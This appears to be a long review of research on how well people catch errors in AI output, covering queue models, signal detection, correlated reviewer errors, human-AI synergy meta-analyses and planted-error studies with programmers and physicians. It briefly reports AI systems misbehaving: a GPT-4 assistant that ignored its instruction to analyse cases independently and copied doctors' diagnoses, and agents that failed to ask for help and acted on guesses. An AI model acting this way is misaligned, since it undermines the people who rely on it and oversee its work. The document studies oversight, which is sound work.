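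A sensible manager may still cut back on checking, because each minute spent on one draft delays all those behind it. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) model this in *Queue & AI* by putting the same exponential curve inside a queue. If a minute of checking uses θ minutes of the agency's time once that delay is counted, the break-even error rate rises from k/(c − R) to θk/(c − R). The agency's best choice is a ten-minute check when θ is about 3 and a two-minute check when θ is about 16.

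In one model of review, reviewers first judge how risky each draft looks and approve the ones that look safest without reading them. In one example, risky drafts become more common, the queue grows, and the level of risk at which reviewers start to check rises from 11% to 33%. They then let more drafts through unread even though more drafts contain errors. Reviewers do this to limit delays, even if they remain attentive, though it would look like complacency from the outside.

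Some escaped errors also return to the same team as extra work. In another of their illustrations, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI it takes half an hour of review, plus more than two hours of correction for the 15% of tasks whose errors escape, so the average falls to 51 minutes. But if a task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives a mean wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without, because a few long corrections delay the tasks behind them. AI shortens the wait only when more than about three tasks arrive every four hours, which is close to overload for the team working by hand.

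The person who checks may not bear the full consequences of an error either. If the manager expects to spend only 60 of the 600 minutes and the client bears the rest, checking for 3.5 minutes is best for the manager, and 10% of reports go out with an error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this gap between a worker's interests and an institution's. In the model, workers choose whether to delegate a task to AI and how hard to check the result. A very small difference in checking skill can switch a worker's best choice from doing the task by hand to delegating it and checking the AI's output.

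Huang and colleagues find that a better AI can make some workers' results worse. In their main example, the worker alone succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. A worker who stops doing the task and passes on the AI's output unchecked saves effort but lowers quality, and an improvement in the AI can make that switch attractive.

### Misses and false alarms

Lijo's manager never "corrects" a figure that was right, but real reviewers do. Signal detection theory accounts for such errors by describing how well an observer tells a signal, here a defect, from noise. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, point out that the theory measures accuracy and bias separately, and that the same measures can be applied to a person, a machine or the two together. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied the theory to operators who work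 with automated alerts, for example in cockpits and power plants. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, used it for people who must detect inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

Suppose every report gives the manager some degree of suspicion. Defective reports look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. The criterion is the degree of suspicion at which the manager rejects a report. With a bell-shaped spread in both groups, as in the model in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), the miss rate is

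Φ(a − d′)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and a is the criterion, which the false-alarm rate fixes.

With a d′ of 2, a manager who wrongly rejects 5% of sound reports misses 36% of defective ones. A more suspicious manager with the same d′, who rejects 20% of sound reports, misses only 12% of defective ones. To miss only 9% while still rejecting no more than 5% of sound reports, a manager would need a d′ of 3. In this model d′ grows with the square root of the evidence, so raising it from 2 to 3 takes 2.25 times as much evidence, whether that comes from a more skilled person, more inspection steps or an automated checker.

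A high catch rate therefore isn't enough to show that a reviewer is good, since one who rejects everything catches every error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI overseers, illustrates its measures with a 99% hit rate and a 58% false-alarm rate. An overseer with both would have a d′ of about 2.1, barely higher than that of the manager who misses 36%. The study also counts "right-reason hits", in which the overseer rejects an error and names the requirement it violated. If a manager at the agency sends back a defective report because of the colour of a chart, when the defect is elsewhere, that is a hit but not a right-reason hit.

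As AI improves, a larger share of a reviewer's alarms are false. If 20 of 100 reports are defective, the more suspicious manager stops about 18 of them, along with 16 sound ones. If only 2 are defective, the same manager, using the same criterion, usually stops both, along with about 20 sound ones. When fewer than one alarm in ten is real, a reviewer is strongly tempted to stop raising them.

### Defects that longer checks miss

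The finding that the escape rate stays level as AI improves is less robust than the finding about over-trust. It depends on the exponential curve, under which a reviewer who has searched for ten minutes is as likely to find a remaining defect in the next minute as in the first. Lijo also tried a curve in which the rate of finding defects rises during the search and one in which it falls, and under both the escape rate changed with the AI's error rate. It also changes if the reviewer stops reading at the first defect, rising slightly from 0.60% when the AI's error rate is 30% to 0.84% when it is 2%.

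Some defects leave no trace in what the reviewer sees. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats access to the relevant cues as necessary for detecting a problem. A manager who reads only the finished report, for example, can't see that refunds were counted as sales. Bartolucci and Vivo include in their model a share of errors that no amount of review removes. If that share were 10% of all defects at the agency, then even with the best check, 2.85% of all reports would go out with an error when 20% of drafts are defective, and 1.05% when 2% are, so a better AI would improve quality as well as speed.

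Lijo also assumes that a draft has at most one defect that matters. If a report has three, and the manager has an independent 86% chance of finding each within ten minutes, the manager misses at least one in 35% of such reports.

### A second check with the same blind spots

Suppose half of the agent's defects are plain, taking 2 minutes on average to find, and half are obscure, taking 20. A ten-minute check finds nearly all the plain ones but misses 61% of the obscure ones, so it misses 31% overall. If a second manager checks the same reports without seeing the first one's notes, 18% of defects get past both. Multiplying the two miss rates would give only 9%, which is too low because the defects the first manager misses are almost all obscure, and the second manager finds them hard to spot too.

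Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, give the general formula:

chance that both miss = (first miss rate × second miss rate) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two checkers tend to fail on the same cases. It is 9 percentage points in the agency example. If each checker were good at what the other found hard, the covariance would be negative, and even a mediocre second checker could be valuable.

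The paper's example is software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays for a human reader. The figures are hypothetical but realistic in size. The software misses 7% of easy cancers and 41% of difficult ones, and the reader using it misses 18.9% of all cancers. Easy cases make up nine-tenths of the cancers, but cutting the software's misses on them to a tenth of their former rate lowers the reader's total only to 18.7%, because the reader's decisions on easy cases hardly depend on the software. The same improvement on difficult cases lowers the total to 17.1%. By the same logic, the agency's second manager should compare the totals with the shop's records instead of rereading the commentary.

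Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear plants have long adjusted for this kind of dependence. A 1983 handbook gives the chance that a second action fails once the first has failed as a + (1 − a)p. Here p is the second action's ordinary failure rate, and a is 0, 5, 14, 50 or 100%, depending on how closely the analyst thinks the two actions are linked. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that these values never had a documented basis. Their own estimates of a, from student operators on a simulator, run from 20% to 100%. But each estimate rests on only one or two double failures, and all of them concern successive actions by one operator. In the agency example, a is about 42% for the two managers, even though they never spoke to each other.

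AI systems that check other AI systems can share blind spots too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer substantially more often if they are accurate overall or come from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models that judge which of two responses is better, found judges from different providers about as correlated as judges from the same one. Both findings may hold, since the tasks differ, but buying the second checker from another company does not guarantee independence.

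A second check by a different model may still help. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code and text. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote them found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a leading model from another developer found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other developer's model, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. The study is small, and its records of the same-model reviews lack the raw output. An agency that wants to know whether its second checker adds anything would do better to plant errors in its own reports and count how many both checkers miss.

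## Experiments comparing the person, the AI and the pair

Researchers can use models to predict what a person and an AI system should achieve together, but only experiments can measure what they do achieve. The most informative experiments measure how well people do a task alone, how well the AI does the same task alone, and how well people do it with the AI's help. The pair shows augmentation if it does better than the person alone, and synergy if it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

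Augmentation, where the pair does better than the person alone, is a good reason to give someone an AI tool. But if the AI could also do the whole job by itself, augmentation doesn't show that the person improves the result.

### Pairs beat people, but not the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the pair. The analysis expresses each effect size as Hedges' g, the difference between two average results in standard deviations.

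On average, pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

When the person was better than the AI working alone, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54) but still better than the person alone (g = 0.74).

One of the studies they discuss found both patterns. Participants either judged whether hotel reviews were fake or classified pictures of birds, and the interface and the AI's accuracy were the same in both tasks.

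| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | Pair minus person | Pair minus better partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

On the reviews, people working alone were right only slightly more than half the time. The AI's help raised their accuracy by 14 percentage points, but they still scored 4 points lower than the AI alone, because they overruled it more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

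A rough calculation shows how much the pair's accuracy depends on settling disagreements well. Suppose that the person's errors and the AI's are independent, and that the pair keeps any answer they agree on. On the reviews, exactly one of them would then be right in about 48% of cases. To reach 69% accuracy overall, the pair must have chosen the right answer in about 60% of those cases, whereas always following the AI would have been right in 69% of them. On the birds, exactly one would be right in 36% of cases, and the pair must have chosen correctly in about 86% of them, compared with 61% if it had always followed the person.

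Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. Part of the explanation may simply be that people tend to stick to their own answers. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed. When two partners disagree on a yes-or-no question, the more accurate one is right more often, so sticking to their own answers helps people who are more accurate than the AI and hurts those who are less accurate.

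The meta-analysis provides less evidence about whether people cover for an AI's weaknesses than its headline result suggests. About 85% of the effect sizes came from decisions among fixed options, where pairs did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.27). Pairs did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images (g = 0.19), but that estimate was based on 34 effect sizes and the true effect could easily be zero.

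In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the complete decision. The account manager, by contrast, supplies a client's unwritten wishes, which the agent never had. Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, and their average effect (g = 0.22) was too uncertain to show a gain or a loss. The analysis also left out tasks that one of the partners could not do alone, where covering for a partner's weakness might matter most.

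### What synergy requires

A pair can beat both partners only if they err on different cases and someone can tell who is right when they disagree.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) uses "opportunity" for cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong, and "risk" for the reverse. If an AI is right 80% of the time and a person would get half of its mistakes right, the pair could reach 90% by always choosing the correct answer when only one of them has it. If the person would get all of the AI's mistakes wrong too, the pair could not exceed 80% this way.

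Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove an exact version of this for yes-or-no decisions. If the pair keeps every answer on which the partners agree, it beats both of them when, and only when, two things hold:

- The pair sides with the person against the AI more often when the person is right than when the AI is.
- The pair sides with the AI against the person more often when the AI is right than when the person is.

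They then examined seven sets of clinical data, covering scans, heart traces and endoscopy videos. Clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and made a final decision. In five of the seven, the AI was simulated. The pair beat both partners in the three datasets where the clinicians had initially been more accurate than the AI, but not in the four where the AI had been more accurate. This matches the pattern in the meta-analysis.

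Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts suggest that the pairs made far more errors because clinicians rejected good advice than because they accepted bad advice (automation bias). Across those four datasets, in the 2,016 cases where the AI was right and the clinician was initially wrong, the clinician kept the wrong answer 66% of the time. In the 1,188 cases where the clinician was initially right and the AI was wrong, the clinician gave up the right answer only 14% of the time. Recording a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice may have made the clinicians more attached to their first answer.

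Assistance can also raise people's accuracy mostly on questions the AI already gets right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the researchers passed 122 questions to people because the AI's confidence was low. This was sensible, since the AI had 76 of them wrong. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the AI had right and by 5.3 points on the 76 it had wrong. The smaller gain could be due to chance.

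### Learning when to trust the AI

People can hardly learn when to trust an AI if nobody tells them which answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that this explains some of the disappointing results. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 had conditions where participants learned the correct answer after each case. A typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice or feedback.

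| Conditions | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The firmest result is in the last row, where explanations without feedback were associated with clear losses. This may be because an explanation can make a wrong answer convincing, and people had no way to learn that the answer was wrong. With feedback, the estimates are positive, but their intervals include zero.

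None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so those that gave it may also have differed in other ways that help pairs. Berger and colleagues checked the other characteristics coded in the meta-analysis, and the direction of the results stayed the same, but this can't rule out differences that nobody coded. Feedback plausibly helps pairs, but this still needs to be tested in a direct experiment.

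Feedback may also be hard to provide outside the laboratory. An account manager who approves a flawed report may hear about the flaw only weeks later, or never if the client doesn't notice. Berger and colleagues warn that late or unreliable feedback hinders learning.

### Generative AI has not closed the gap

Most of the AI in the 2024 analysis was not generative. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI. As of October 2026, the new analysis covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35).

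Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, so the synergy figure rests on a small part of the evidence. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the result is close to the earlier one, which came from an almost entirely different set of studies.

In the new analysis, both augmentation and synergy were greater where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This supports the idea that people cover the AI's weakest abilities, but the comparison is between separate experiments that also differed in many other ways.

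Averages can also hide tasks on which people do worse with AI. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a field experiment with management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, included a task chosen to lie outside the AI's reach. On that task, consultants who used AI worked faster but were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. The pair was less accurate than the person alone, so there wasn't even augmentation. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between what AI can and can't do, which users may cross without noticing.

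Kahn (2025), in *The problem with ‘human in the loop’ AI?*, describes an experiment in which business professors at New York University and Emory University compared advertisements for beauty products. Advertisements made entirely by AI did best. Advertisements that people made and AI then edited did worse than those people made alone. Kahn points out that the researchers didn't test the reverse, with AI drafting and people editing, which is how the account manager works.

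### Does it matter who goes first?

Kahn also reports that doctors and ChatGPT together produced better diagnoses than either alone, but only when ChatGPT went first. He doesn't name the study, but *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), which most closely fits his description, reported a weaker result.

Seventy US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. They used a version of GPT-4 instructed to make its own diagnosis, compare it with the doctor's and comment on the differences. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, and could revise their answer after reading the AI's. Two physicians graded each case without knowing which group it came from.

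| Who diagnosed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctor with ordinary resources | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both orders clearly improved on the doctors' unaided work. The AI alone had the highest average, but its lead over the pairs was small enough to be chance, and its score came from only 30 sampled answers, according to Everett and colleagues' preprint. The trial therefore shows augmentation but gives no evidence of synergy.

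The three-point gap between the two orders could also be due to chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect differences of about ten points or more. Order did seem to matter for the final diagnosis and next steps, where doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. This was one of several secondary comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated.

The AI's behaviour may be part of the reason. When the doctor went first, the AI received the doctor's answers along with the case. It was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them, but it apparently did not. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. If the AI copies the doctor's diagnoses, it is less likely to suggest ones the doctor missed.

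### Helping an agent in the middle of a task

Diagnosis experiments test whether two complete opinions are better than one. Experiments with computer-using agents come closer to testing whether people can cover an AI's weaknesses, because a person can supply just the step that the agent gets wrong.

*CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension in which an agent proposes each action and carries it out after five seconds unless the user objects. The user can pause the agent, do a few steps by hand, then return control. Three of the paper's authors played the user on 27 web tasks, first with an agent running on GPT-4o, then with one running on a much smaller model, Llama 8B.

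*ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate professional software, compares two ways of getting help. Either an expert watches the agent and takes over after seeing a serious error, or the agent has to ask for help. The experiment tested a GPT-5 agent in the code editor VS Code.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) reports the developers' test of the web agent described earlier. A language model simulated a knowledgeable user who had a written plan for solving each of 162 research questions and could guide the agent.

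| System | Who helped | Agent alone | With help | Amount of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CowPilot, GPT-4o | Three authors | 48% | 95% | 15% of steps |
| CowPilot, Llama 8B | Three authors | 4% | 81% | 47% of steps |
| ProSoftArena, harder tasks | Expert who could take over | 27% | 73% | 2.9 interventions per task |
| ProSoftArena, harder tasks | Expert who waited for a request | 27% | 33% | 0.3 requests per task |
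| Magentic-UI | Language model with a plan | 30% | 52% | Requests in 10% of tasks |

A little help where the agent was failing made a large difference, as the models of weak links predict. In CowPilot, users most often stepped in when the agent repeated an action that didn't work or clicked something obviously wrong. With GPT-4o, users did about one step per task, compared with about ten for a person working alone.

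CowPilot is also the only one of the three that measured the same users working alone. They completed 89% of the tasks. The pair with GPT-4o did better than either partner alone, but it beat the users by only six points, or fewer than two of the 27 tasks. The users had also built the system, so they probably knew its failings better than an ordinary user would. With the weaker agent, the pair did worse than the users alone, even though the person still did nearly half the steps.

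The share of steps also understates the human effort, because it doesn't count the time CowPilot's users had to spend watching every proposed action so they could object within five seconds.

*ProSoftArena* measured how long the experts spent correcting the agent, but not how long they spent watching it. Corrections took 47.5 seconds per task on the harder tasks and 16 seconds on the easier ones. Across the whole benchmark, which covers 13 programs, an expert working without an agent takes an average of 83 seconds for a harder task and 15 for an easier one. The comparison is rough because the corrected tasks were in VS Code and may take more or less time than the average. But it suggests that on easy tasks, the experts' corrections improved quality but took about as long as doing the job by hand.

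### Agents that don't ask

The two ProSoftArena rows for the harder tasks suggest that agents still need watching because they don't always ask for help when they need it. The same expert help was available in both, but when the agent had to ask for it, it did so only about once in three tasks, and its success rate rose by 7 points, compared with 47 when a person watched. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 15 tasks, so the exact gap is uncertain. On the easier tasks, the agent never asked for help, even though it failed 44% of them.

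*DeskCraft* (2026), which tests agents in desktop software with scripted user messages, found the same weakness in two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6. Some tasks leave out a necessary detail, and the agents are instructed to ask when something is ambiguous or missing. Both models had their lowest success rates on these tasks, usually because they acted on a first guess. They did best when the user told them exactly what to correct. These agents can use context once someone supplies it, but they are poor at recognising when it is missing.

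A fixed rule can replace the agent's judgment about when to ask. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026), an agent playing a crafting game asked an expert for help after a set number of failures. On a difficult task, raising that number from one to three cut the human share of the work from nearly 30% to 10%. Above three, the success rate fell sharply. But such a rule can't catch defects that don't register as failures, such as the tuna appetizers that the web agent overlooked.

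### Real users and simulated ones

Simulated users make such experiments cheap and repeatable, but they can distort the result. In 18% of tasks, Magentic-UI's agent didn't produce a final answer and the simulated user supplied one, so some of the 22-point gain may have come from a second attempt at the question instead of better guidance. The developers regard the gain as a lower bound because real users can step in without being asked, but this holds only if real users notice when they are needed.

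*Collaborative Gym* (2024) tested both kinds of user. In 150 sessions, 99 people worked with a GPT-4o agent to plan trips, write the literature section of a research paper or analyse data. The pair's result beat the agent's own in 86% of comparisons for trips, 66% for literature sections and 74% for data analysis. These tasks depend on preferences and knowledge that the original request leaves out, so they are a fair test of context memory and client judgment. But nobody did the tasks without the agent, so the experiment can't show whether the pair beat the person working alone.

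When a language model played the user, the same type of agent finished 74% of its travel plans within 30 steps, compared with 87% when it worked alone, but the plans it finished were better. Every session with a real person produced a result, because people kept pushing the work to completion. A simulation can miss this contribution.

Communication failures also occurred in 65% of the sessions with real people. For example, agents gave no progress updates or summarised their actions badly. Users made between 21% and 32% of their contributions by working directly on the plan, text or data instead of sending the agent a message.

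In longer projects, people seem to help mostly by giving the agent information or guidance. Participants in *Atria Dawn* (2026) recalled the most consequential difficulty in each of 588 tasks. Human help resolved 76% of these difficulties, and the agents recovered unaided from 23%. In about 35% of cases, someone added context or clarified the request, and in another 35%, someone diagnosed the problem or changed the method. People took over the work in fewer than 1%. These figures rely on participants' memories and include only difficulties that somebody noticed.

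Noticing errors is a separate problem, and a better display may not solve it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display for Magentic-UI that listed each task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people used it to judge finished answers. They found errors faster than with the original display, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

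## Experiments with planted errors: what reviewers miss

A human-AI pair's overall score reflects both the AI errors the person catches and the good answers the person spoils. To measure separately how well people catch errors, researchers give them AI output with mistakes planted in known places and count how many remain after the review. Song used the same method to test AI reviewers.

Planting errors also saves time. In one 2026 experiment, 36 programmers faced a total of 71 drafts with a silent defect. If 2% of an agent's drafts had such a defect, people would have to review about 3,550 drafts to come across that many. But people in these experiments meet errors much more often than they would with a good agent, and the share they catch depends partly on how common errors are.

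### Why people miss more when errors are rare

This idea draws on older human-factors research. In a 1993 experiment on complacency, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do flight-simulation tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. People missed more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. Apparently, people watch a machine more closely when they have recently seen it perform badly.

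In visual-search experiments, people also miss a larger share of targets, such as weapons in X-rays of bags, when few of the images contain one.

Some of this is what a sensible reviewer would do. In Lijo's model, the account manager's best check finds 96% of the defects when 20% of drafts are defective. When only 2% are defective, the best check is much shorter, so it finds only 58% of the defects.

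A reviewer who spends the same time on every report may still catch a smaller share, because rarer defects call for stronger grounds before stopping a report. Suppose the manager regards a missed defect as ten times as costly as a false alarm. The manager should then stop any report that has more than a 1-in-11 chance of being defective. If a proportion p of all reports are defective, signal detection theory puts the best criterion at

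a = d′/2 + ln((1 − p) / 10p) / d′

With a d′ of 2, as in the earlier example, this gives:

| Defective reports | Share of defects caught | Defects that escape, per 100 reports | Sound reports stopped, per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93% | 1.4 | 24 |
| 2% | 58% | 0.8 | 4 |

The manager is equally skilled and attentive in both rows. When the agent makes a tenth as many errors, the number that escape falls by only about 40%, because the manager now gives most suspicious reports the benefit of the doubt. A low catch rate therefore does not prove complacency, but it does mean that a person adds less protection to a good agent than their record with a bad one would suggest.

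### Programmers checking an agent's code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 programmers to use an AI coding agent for six short Python tasks, such as working out members' bills or merging class times. The agent wrote the code. Participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before they could hand over each task, the code had to pass hidden automated checks. Participants were told in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

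The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it had a silent defect that passed the checks, and in the last two it failed the checks, with a comment explaining the problem. In one of the silent defects, the code for members' bills ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, which resembled the advertising agent's mistake with refunded orders. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not reveal this, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the bill should be zero.

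Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. The rate varied widely between defects. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing error, but only one of 12 fixed code that wrongly merged classes held back to back. The 39% therefore depends as much on these six defects as on the programmers.

The researchers traced what people did in each task, which shows where the other 43 checks fell short:

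| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added only generic checks, such as rerunning an existing example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it properly | 4 |

In 37 of the 43 failures, the programmer had done more checking than the rules required, so complacency, in the sense of not looking, explains few of them. Most programmers looked in the wrong place, often by asking the agent to check its own code without saying what might be wrong. If an employer required one more check, programmers would probably do another generic one.

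Participants also had little sense of when they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high for missed defects as for fixed ones. A workflow that sends code to a second reviewer only when the first is unsure would have let most of these errors through.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their thoroughness nearly a point higher, on a five-point scale, in the task where they fixed the defect. But the ratings were useful only for comparing the same person's work on different tasks, because people who generally rated themselves highly didn't check more than people who gave themselves low ratings.

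Tasks in which people fixed the defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for the rest. Some of the extra time went on repairing the code, so the gap doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have found the missed defects. Successful tasks also had a larger share of time without typing (62%, compared with 43% in unsuccessful ones), which fits with more reading and thinking. Keystroke rates and cursor movements did not distinguish successful tasks from unsuccessful ones.

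Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect. These results support Bainbridge's worry about asking people to check work they could not have done themselves, and suggest that practice in delegating doesn't make up for a lack of skill.

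In the experiment, a visible failure may also have made participants more careful only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. A single success might be enough to restore trust, which would fit the 1993 finding.

But the 9% comes from six people, and one more success would have doubled it. Different tasks also appeared in different positions and varied widely in difficulty, although the gap remained after adjusting for this. Overall, participants fixed about the same share of silent defects before meeting a visible failure in a round (39%) as afterwards (40%). The researchers call the evidence for a short-lived effect suggestive.

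### Doctors checking drafted messages

Programmers can test code by running it, but a doctor who reviews an AI-drafted reply to a patient has to compare it with the patient's message and with medical knowledge. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues tested 20 primary care physicians on this task. Each reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. On average the physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one dealt with all four.

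Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a drug, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug, and only five of the 20 physicians flagged that error.

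Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent each flawed draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four physicians per draft made edits but left the error in place. An edit therefore does not show that a physician verified the draft. This matters for hospitals that track editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots needed to edit nearly all drafts before sending them.

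After the exercise, 90% of the physicians said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have lowered the physicians' vigilance. That is plausible, but the study can't test it because all the physicians saw the same proportion of flawed drafts. The study also had no physicians write replies without AI, and some might have overlooked the signs of a blood clot in the patient's message even without a draft.

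In the cases of the blood clot and the diabetic child, the draft left something out. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from recorded conversations, says omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. It also includes a much more encouraging result: human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were very common in those notes, which should make reviewers look harder, and a misheard word often leaves a sentence that sounds wrong. The contrast suggests that a reviewer's catch rate in one kind of work is a poor guide to the rate in another.

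### Wrong advice, or wrong advice from a machine?

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial of how flawed AI advice affects diagnosis. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to consult diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT alongside their usual resources.

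Half of the physicians were offered ChatGPT's unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from graded the answers.

| Measure | Unaltered suggestions | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
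| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases. If the errors did no harm in the three cases without false advice, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points in the other three. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the false advice was presumably larger.

Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information, not of automation. They have a good case, because both groups were offered advice from a machine, accurate for one group and partly false for the other. No group received the same false diagnoses from a colleague or a textbook, which could well have misled them just as much. A doctor can also reach the wrong answer after weighing the evidence carefully, which would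 not be automation bias.

The objection has little bearing on whether trained people filter out an AI's errors, because the false advice lowered the doctors' scores whatever the reason. It matters more for choosing a remedy. Reminding doctors that machines make mistakes may help if they defer to machines in particular, but if plausible false advice from any source misleads them, they need an independent way to check it.

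### When the AI explains itself

An obvious remedy is for the AI to give its reasons, so that people can spot bad ones. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two large online experiments. *Nature Medicine* published them in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*.

In one experiment, 623 people with no medical background each judged whether the spots in 12 pictures were melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or harmless moles. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Every participant saw its answer and a confidence score. Some also saw a heat map of the parts of the picture that had influenced the answer, some saw similar pictures, and some read an explanation written by a language model.

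The AI raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, mostly by helping people recognise harmless moles. The effect depended on whether the AI was right:

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Change in accuracy, AI right | Change in accuracy, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
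| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. They persuaded people even when dermatologists had rated them as poor. In one case the AI mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, and the reason given was that the two halves of the spot did not match. That is a real warning sign of melanoma, and a lay person had no way of knowing that it was misleading here.

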